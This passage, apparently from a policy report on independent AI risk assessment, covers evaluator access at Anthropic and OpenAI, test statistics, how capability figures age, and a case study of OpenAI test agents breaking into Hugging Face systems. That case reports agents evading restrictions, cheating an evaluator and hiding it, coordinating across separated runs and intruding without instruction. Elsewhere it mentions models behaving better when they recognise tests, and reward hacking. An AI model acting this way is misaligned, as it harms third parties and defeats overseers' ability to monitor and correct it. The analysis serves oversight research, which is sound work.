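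METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

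Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold these examples, because describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But a reader of the public report would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the public at least learned of the reviewers' doubts.

In October Anthropic replaced these terms with what it called employee-like access for six METR staff. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

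METR's next major report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had extensive redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

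METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative about the risk. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors progress faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they cannot repeat the analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important as well as access.

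Anthropic's public and private statements on this subject also differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly acknowledged a large gain in research speed from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both statements could be true, but only the private one showed how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

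### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
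| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using the model's internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

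The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not allow a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

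The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give OpenAI considerable control. The company approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

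Critics consider the agreements too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said staff interviews matter because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

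The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for an international assessor, because those models are the best guide to what the public will be able to use next. Transluce will test at least one of them.

### Who can compel a company to answer

The EU's scientific panel has a legal route to company information. The AI Act established it to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. They may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interests are public, which is stricter than the rules for the UN Panel.

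The EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate.

To get a document from a company, the panel must send the Commission a substantiated request, and the Commission decides whether to ask the company for it. The Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint panel members to help, and require access that may include source code. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

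This is much stronger than a voluntary agreement, but it has gaps. The Commission can decline the panel's request, and confidentiality rules restrict what the panel can tell others. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

The UN Panel has no right to company information. Resolution 79/325 does not require companies or governments to supply it, and a General Assembly resolution could not bind a private company anyway. The panel can invite companies to contribute, and governments can pass on what their own laws allow.

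### No violations in 1,000 test runs

Suppose a company reports that its new model broke no safety rules in 1,000 test runs. If each run has the same independent probability *p* of a violation, the probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

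If people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 violations a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the upper bound down to one violation a day, the company would need about 30 million test runs with no violations.

Even the 0.3% depends on conditions that an outsider cannot check from the headline result.

| What the assessor discovers | Effect on the result |
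|---|---|
| The company used 50 scenarios 20 times each, and repeats always gave the same result | There were only 50 independent tests, so the bound rises to 5.8%, or about 580,000 violations a day |
| The grading software detects only half of violations | The bound doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 a day |
| The company ran 20 batches of 1,000 and reported only a clean one | Even with a true rate of 0.3%, there was a 64% chance of at least one clean batch |
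| The model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual | The tests set no limit on violations in real use |

The hardest problem to correct is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may do this more often than it believes. Incident logs and samples of real use would help because they do not rely on artificial tests, though people would have to agree on how to protect users' privacy.

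An assessor should ask the company for the number of distinct test scenarios, the grader's error rate and a list of every batch of tests it ran. None of these would reveal how the company trained the model. The assessor should also consider how severe the violations are, since one usable recipe for a biological weapon could do far more harm than 30,000 rude replies a day.

### A protocol for company evidence

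An assessment body could handle such evidence in four steps.

1. **Ask in writing.** The body sends the same specific questions to every company concerned and publishes them, with a deadline.
2. **Label each finding.** The report states who produced the evidence, who checked it and what the checker saw. The label determines how much confidence the finding can have.
3. **Record refusals.** The report lists what the body requested, what each company supplied and the reasons it gave for withholding the rest. It also explains how the missing evidence could change the finding.
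4. **Give a few reviewers confidential access.** The body chooses them, publishes their interests and sets the rules before they see anything. Companies may redact only for reasons on a published list, such as security, and must do so within a fixed period, for example 14 days. An independent person settles disputes. The reviewers always state whether redactions affected their conclusions.

The next table suggests limits for the second step, using the IPBES grades.

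| Who produced and checked the evidence | Highest grade it can support |
|---|---|
| Anyone produced it, and independent groups repeated the test with similar results | Well established |
| A company produced it, and an independent assessor examined the underlying records | Established but incomplete |
| A company produced it, and an assessor saw only the company's own account | Inconclusive, with the assessor's opinion beside it |
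| A company produced it, and nobody outside checked it | No grade; the report attributes the claim to the company and bases no main finding on it alone |

These limits are a matter of judgement. The second row limits the grade for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic because outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence and METR was very uncertain about the result. This may seem harsh, but a similar finding by another assessor at another company would justify a higher grade.

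A company's unfavourable admissions deserve somewhat more trust than its reassurances, because it has little reason to invent a break-in by its own model. Not every alarming claim deserves this extra trust, since a statement that a model is dangerously capable can also work as advertising.

Under this protocol, the entry on the 1,000 runs might read: "The company reports no violations in 1,000 test runs. Nobody outside the company has checked this. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, and the company reported all of them, the violation rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 30,000 violations a day. The company declined to provide a list of all its tests." An official could use this entry without training in statistics.

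### Secrecy, security and goodwill

Companies can reasonably object to sharing trade secrets with a panel that includes their competitors' employees, as the UN Panel does. OpenAI, for example, would be unwise to send it details of a training method. Restricting access to a few reviewers without ties to competitors would remove most of the problem. Many useful facts, such as how many tests a company ran, are not valuable secrets. But METR's experience suggests that the most informative evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating is also the most commercially sensitive. Readers may have to trust the reviewers on that question without seeing the evidence.

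Security is a stronger reason to keep the group small. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and some records describe working cyberattacks or weaknesses in a company's defences. Reviewers could read such records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, much as Transluce will use devices that OpenAI provides.

Reviewers' nationality makes it harder for an international body to examine evidence held by AI companies. The US government might object if a Chinese or Russian expert examined an American company's most capable model. But if only Americans could examine it, other countries would have good reason to doubt the findings. The body could propose several reviewers from countries that the company's government accepts, and let other members question them about their methods. Some governments would still feel excluded, but they would learn more than they do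 from company announcements.

Assessors' dependence on the companies' goodwill is the hardest problem to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments voluntarily, after public pressure and pledges to the US government, and they could offer less access next time. An assessor who hopes to return may soften a criticism without being asked. Commercial ties add to this risk. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

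Publishing refusals puts some pressure on companies to cooperate, especially if a competitor has answered the same question. Rotating the reviewers would also help, since no reviewer would depend on being invited back. But a company that expects a very damaging result may prefer to be listed as refusing. To get evidence from such a company, an international body would need governments to require access by law, as the EU can for models on its market.

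## Keeping assessments current as capabilities change

An assessor with full access to every company's records would still be describing models that developers will soon replace. An assessment body can estimate how fast its findings go out of date and schedule its publications accordingly.

### How quickly a figure ages

If a measured capability doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *n* months old is too low by a factor of 2<sup>*n*/*d*</sup>. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software task that leading AI agents can complete.

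| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of, if doubling takes seven months | Too low by a factor of, if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |

After two years, the range is so wide that a reader can tell the figure is badly out of date but cannot calculate the current one.

A report's figures start to go out of date at its evidence cut-off, and readers rely on them until the next edition. The second International AI Safety Report came out two months after its cut-off. If the next edition follows a year later, the old figures will be 14 months old by then, and 4 to 11 times too low. Publishing every six months would reduce the maximum age to eight months, while halving the time between cut-off and publication would only reduce it to 13 months.

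### Why one measure is not enough

The doubling time comes from METR, which calls its measure the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, the fast end of the UN Panel's range. But models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of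 the evaluations useful.

Individual time horizons are also very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

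The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's rerun of the analysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could make a model's time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals five to eight months of progress at the UN Panel's doubling times. The ageing formula is therefore better at estimating how much a figure has changed than at estimating its current value.

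Doublings in AI time horizons also do not all represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates of what AI agents can do also depend on the success rate required. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, was about five hours for the leading model it had measured by mid-January. Both figures were reasonable, but an official who saw only the first would get a very different impression of agents' abilities from one who saw only the second.

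Other measures have changed at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. For example, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An assessor who tracked only loss would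 have missed that difference.

Benchmarks can also greatly overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths, or time horizons, extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. The comparison is a good reason not to use time horizons to forecast job losses, but it is less relevant to cyberattacks, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt has worked.

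The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so a report that gave only the 100% would have hidden how much the adaptation helped. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the setup determined which model was ahead. A report that gave the March score without a date would have badly misled its readers by November.

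### How long reports take

Climate assessments are the slowest. According to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers. Its volume on physical climate science alone drew more than 78,000 comments. The seventh cycle began in 2023 and should take six to seven years.

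| Assessment | Production time | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, seventh cycle | Six to seven years | Experts comment on a first draft and experts and governments on a second. Governments then comment on the summary and approve it line by line. |
| IPBES, business and biodiversity | July 2022 to February 2026 | Reviewers sent over 6,000 comments, and governments approved the summary line by line. |
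| Second International AI Safety Report | About a year, including planning | Subject experts commented on early drafts. Government nominees, senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations commented on a combined draft. |
| UN Panel, *Preliminary Report* | Less than five months | Members reviewed each other's work. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until later. |

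The UN Panel's members did their work in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The International AI Safety Report took longer but had two stages of outside review, so an annual report can include outside review.

IPBES used its fast track for the business assessment, yet 43 months passed between scoping and approval. The fast-track procedure takes a little over two years, so well over a year of that time must have fallen outside it. The procedure speeds up only part of the process, and governments still have to agree on the scope, nominate experts and approve the summary. The authors are volunteers with other jobs, and they had to respond to all 6,000 comments.

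The timing of meetings adds to the delay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 8 February 2026* (2026) reports that the next two Plenaries will take place in the second half of 2027 and the second half of 2028. A draft that misses the first will wait about a year for the second. An AI body would save more time by removing this wait than by asking volunteers to write faster.

### Updates between full reports

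The International AI Safety Report published two short Key Updates in 2025 because the field was changing too fast for an annual report alone. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Each dealt with a small part of the full report's subject, so neither required revising the whole report.

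However, the updates came late in the cycle. The first edition appeared in January. Readers waited almost nine months for the first update, then got both updates and a new edition within four months. Over nine months, a figure for task length falls behind by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. Spacing the updates evenly would have helped more than adding a third update.

In its July report, the UN Panel named possible subjects for thematic briefs, including child safety, the environment and financial markets. It published the first brief in September 2026. Governments can learn from a list like this which subjects to expect, but not what would prompt the panel to issue a brief. If the panel has complete discretion, critics can accuse it of choosing alarming events and ignoring reassuring ones.

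### Living reviews in medicine

Medicine has more experience of keeping assessments current. A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question using a published method, then combines their results. In 2014 Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed making some of these reviews "living", which means that the reviewers keep searching, often every month, and add important new studies as they appear. This is worth the effort when the question matters to a decision, the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer.

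The World Health Organization used a living guideline for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it conditionally recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of going to hospital. Doctors could see which version was current and why the advice had changed.

Living reviews suit questions about AI that stay the same as models change, such as whether AI help makes novices more successful at laboratory biology. Reviewers could list each study with its model and date, and compare results across generations of models. Living reviews will not work for every question, however. A new trial of remdesivir adds evidence about the same drug, but a test of a new model measures a different system, so averaging its score with those of older models would not show what current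 models can do.

Living reviews have no natural end, so a body should maintain only a few and decide in advance when to stop updating each one, for example after a year in which no new study changed its conclusion.

### Using AI to review the literature

AI could reduce the workload. The UN Panel reports that AI-assisted screening may have cut the work of selecting papers by roughly 60% in some research settings. Buck and colleagues discuss how the IPCC could use AI to find literature, draft the synthesis and help readers search the finished report. They warn that automated searches restricted to databases of peer-reviewed papers could miss other reports and Indigenous knowledge. This restriction would be worse for a body assessing AI risk, since much of the evidence on frontier models appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts.

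Missed papers are hard to detect. If a tool screens 10,000 papers and discards 6,000, including ten that matter, a researcher who checks 300 of the discarded papers at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten. It is better to test the tool first on papers that experts already know to be important, including some that are old, obscure or not in English.

A model used for drafting may also invent a source or lose the careful wording that tells readers how uncertain a finding is. In one of Buck and colleagues' four scenarios, outsiders use AI to produce rival versions of official assessments from the same literature. An expert body could not work faster than these outsiders, but it has the advantage that identifiable people have argued about the evidence and will answer for the result.

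Using a frontier model to screen evidence creates a conflict of interest, because the model's developer is one of the companies the body assesses. The body could run the same search with models from competing developers, publish the instructions it gave them and have people read every source behind a main finding. It should not let a model assign the grades.

### A two-speed design

An assessment body could combine an annual report with short briefs. The annual report would cover the whole field, with two rounds of outside review and comments from governments. A brief would answer one question within six weeks. The body would publish in advance what triggers a brief, to limit suspicion about its choice of questions.

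| Trigger | Possible threshold | Protection against false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | A frontier model passes a published level on two different measures | Someone outside the developer runs the tests, using the same setup as before |
| Serious incident | A developer or government confirms that an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did | The brief separates confirmed facts from claims |
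| Challenge to a finding | New evidence could change the grade of a main finding | Two members who did not write the finding agree |
| Upcoming decision | Twenty governments ask about a decision due within six months | The body can decline |

These thresholds are illustrative. A trigger would require the body to decide within a week whether to write a brief, and to publish its reasons if it declined. This lets the body use its judgement when, for example, a model has passed a test by memorising the answers. The trigger requires two measures because a single one may fail, as METR's did above 16 hours.

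One brief for each doubling of task length would mean two or three a year. Incidents and requests would add more, but the UN Panel's members are unpaid and have other jobs. A limit of six briefs a year would force the body to choose the most important subjects.

The six weeks could be divided as follows:

1. In the first week, the body publishes the question, names the authors and checks their interests.
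2. In the second and third weeks, the authors gather evidence and write a draft.
3. In the fourth week, at least three outside experts review it, including one likely to disagree. Any company that the brief discusses can point out factual errors but has no veto.
4. In the fifth week, the authors revise the draft and members record any dissent.
5. In the sixth week, the body translates the summary and publishes the brief with the reviewers' comments.

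During those six weeks, a figure for task length would fall behind by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is small enough to accept for the sake of outside review.

### Evidence dates and expiry dates

Each main finding should carry the date of its newest important evidence and an expiry date, after which readers should not rely on it without a fresh check. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a figure for it will be wrong by a factor of *k* after *d* × log<sub>2</sub>*k* months, so the body can set the expiry date by choosing the largest error it will tolerate. If it tolerates a factor of two, the finding expires after one doubling time, which is four months on the faster estimate.

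Other expiry dates depend on judgement.

| Finding | Suggested expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading agents can complete software tasks of up to a stated length | 4 months | This is the shorter doubling time |
| No model can do a particular task | 3 months | One new model could disprove it |
| A model has done a particular task | None | Later models cannot undo the result, though someone may find an error in the test |
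| AI works worse in underrepresented languages | 12 months | The gap has changed slowly |
| A few countries have most of the computing power | 24 months | Data centres take years to build |

Findings about what AI cannot do need the most attention, because they reassure readers and go out of date first. Forecasts need expiry dates too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at year's end was 24 hours. By 5 March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

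When a finding expires, the body can renew it with a new date, revise it or mark it as expired. Renewal may take an expert an hour. The body should leave expired findings online, since researchers and courts may need to know what governments had read when they made a decision.

### Correcting mistakes

Readers should be able to tell updates from corrections, because frequent updates are a sign of a changing field and frequent corrections are a sign of careless work. For example, a report that stated in March that frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 needs an update if the figure was right at the time but is now out of date, and a correction if the figure came from misreading the results.

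METR keeps a public log of changes to its time-horizon measurements. In the entry for 3 March 2026, it reported correcting a statistical mistake that had affected them. The disclosure was prompt and honest, but a government that had used the old numbers would also need to know which of its own conclusions the correction changed.

The IPCC had no adequate procedure when critics challenged its claim about Himalayan glaciers. It acknowledged the error in January 2010, almost three years after publication, and adopted a formal protocol for handling errors in 2011. An AI body could set up a procedure before its first report:

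1. Anyone can report a possible error through a public form, and the body replies within five working days.
2. An expert who did not write the passage checks it, and the body decides within 30 days. It can put a warning beside the passage in the meantime if the error could be dangerous.
3. A public log shows the old wording, the new wording, the reason and any change to the grade.
4. The body notifies every government and corrects later documents that repeat the mistake.

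The body should log rejected complaints as well. Otherwise, a company that wants to weaken a finding could keep submitting the same objection in private.

### What a fast brief can leave out

Fast publication has caused serious mistakes. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of records from 96,000 COVID-19 patients, which claimed that the drug hydroxychloroquine increased deaths. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug three days later. Outside researchers noticed implausible numbers, and the company that supplied the data would not let independent auditors see the full records. The journal retracted the study on 4 June, a day after the trial resumed.

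The reviewers needed to see the records, so more weeks of comments on the text might not have revealed the problem. The IPCC's glacier error also went uncorrected through a process that took years.

| A brief can shorten or omit | A brief must keep |
|---|---|
| Long comment periods | At least one reviewer who had no part in the writing and may disagree |
| A search of the whole field | A check of the original source for every main finding |
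| Meetings in person | Declarations of interests, and recusal |
| Line-by-line approval by governments | Grades, with limits on company evidence that nobody has checked |
| Full translation | A record of dissent |
| Detailed background | A security check for details that could help an attacker |

If the authors can't complete a check in the second column within six weeks, they should publish later or remove the finding. They could still issue a short notice of what they know and when they expect to know more.

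Working quickly may damage the body's legitimacy more than its credibility. A small ministry may be unable to comment within a week, particularly if the draft is only in English, and experts in poorer countries may have less time for unpaid work at short notice. To compensate, the body could treat a brief's findings as provisional until the next annual report, so that anyone who missed the short review would have time to challenge them. Governments that need to act sooner could still use the brief.

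## A worked case: the UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN Panel faced most of these problems at once in its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held most of the records that could explain why, and experts disagreed about what the break-in meant. Four days before the brief's release, OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents.

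### Ten weeks from disclosure to brief

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents' activity ran from May to July. They got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, and broke into some of the systems at both companies. They took each step without a person telling them to. The known damage was limited. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

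Details came out slowly. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, described growing calls for disclosure in late July. OpenAI published its full account a month later, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the further incidents.

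| Date in 2026 | Weeks after first disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 24 July | 1 | AI executives press OpenAI for details |
| 29 July | 2 | Hugging Face corrects part of its account |
| 26 August | 6 | OpenAI publishes a 38-page technical report |
| 30 August | 6 | METR's investigation is public |
| 17 September | 9 | OpenAI discloses six more incidents |
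| 21 September | 10 | The UN Panel releases its brief |

The panel was right not to publish in the first two weeks, because it would have repeated claims that the companies later changed. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its statement to clarify that Modal, a cloud company, had not been hacked. OpenAI later added that its models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the companies date and explain them.

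After OpenAI and METR published their findings, the panel had about three weeks to use them, which is a short time even for a six-week brief.

### Who produced the evidence

For its September brief, the panel drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, a better mix of sources than it had used for some findings in July. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a flyingpenguin blog post, objected that the panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model relied on two Anthropic pages and a Mozilla post by a participant in an Anthropic project. In the September case, Hugging Face was the victim. It had recorded more than 17,000 attack events and had little reason to play down what OpenAI's agents did.

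But Hugging Face could record only what reached its own systems. OpenAI holds the evidence about how it trained the agents, what instructions it gave them and what they wrote while reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces METR's description of its access. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

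The break-in is therefore much better documented than its causes. Six days is also a short time to investigate activity that ran from May to July.

The panel also could not be sure that it knew of every relevant incident. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported a related case that OpenAI had kept from the public. If similar incidents remain undisclosed, an assessor could underestimate how often agents behave this way.

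### What the panel treated as established

The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later.

| Status in the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Shown by the incident | Agents evaded restrictions, tried to conceal cheating and compromised another company's systems |
| Possible | The same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents, and a local failure could spread across borders |
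| Not predicted | Whether or when a severe loss of control will happen |

The panel also does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. The incident ended, but the panel does not think this shows that people could stop a more capable agent. The panel's reasoning is sound, but by the same reasoning, a failure in one company's tests does not show that a more capable agent would escape a well-protected system.

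The panel describes two effects of training with rewards that could lead to unwanted goals. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that awards the score. A model that gains from either during training may do something similar elsewhere.

The panel made no recommendations. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This may be its most useful observation for governments, because it gives them a reason to share incident reports whatever their views on the risk of catastrophe.

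### Unwanted goals or neglected security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two interpretations of the incident in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The "default interpretation" was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The sentence about cybersecurity practices does not identify who overlooked them. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

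OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and mainly to a highly capable research model that it had not released. A misaligned system pursues something its developers did not intend.

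OpenAI's technical report supports both interpretations. Its plan includes stronger security for research systems, monitoring of models' reasoning, and changes to training. The company also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, which suggests that the research environment had weaker protection.

Outside experts disagreed about what to emphasise. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the incident "a clear example of AI misalignment". It compared the incident to a case in which a model had to prevent sorting errors in a list and deleted the whole list, which left no errors.

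Two weeks after the brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most detailed criticism of it, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the system had done what OpenAI built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and leaves rules weak or unenforced. They thought the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that AI companies benefit when people see such failures as signs of how powerful their models are.

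The two sides are closer on the mechanism than this suggests. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut to a fixed goal is doing roughly what the panel calls reward hacking. Poor security explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. The test conditions the critics describe might explain that, and so might the agents' training. Much of the remaining dispute is about who is to blame, which experiments on models cannot settle.

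Tucker and Dignum's group has a stronger point about language. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. But the group quotes a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit other agents. Nobody can observe willingness in a log, so the panel could instead have written that the agents' text described giving up a reward and that the agents then acted accordingly.

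The critics go too far in the other direction when they treat the agents' written reasoning as merely plausible text. If an agent writes a plan to evade a restriction and then carries it out, the text is useful evidence about its behaviour, whether or not the agent understands anything.

The critics also wanted the panel to put more weight on legal liability. The panel discussed liability, but added that applying it to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. Since the panel may not recommend policies, it could not have endorsed liability as the solution. It could still have scrutinized technical controls in the same way, and the critics think it gave those controls far more attention than liability.

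### An audit of the brief

The table compares the brief with five procedures from earlier sections and also covers how the brief handles versions. "Partly met" means the passage satisfies part of the standard. "Not shown" means the published statements do not show whether the panel followed the procedure.

| Procedure | Mark | Passage or fact that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Partly met | The panel lists "disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research" |
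| Confidence terms | Partly met | On human marginalisation or extinction, "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available" |
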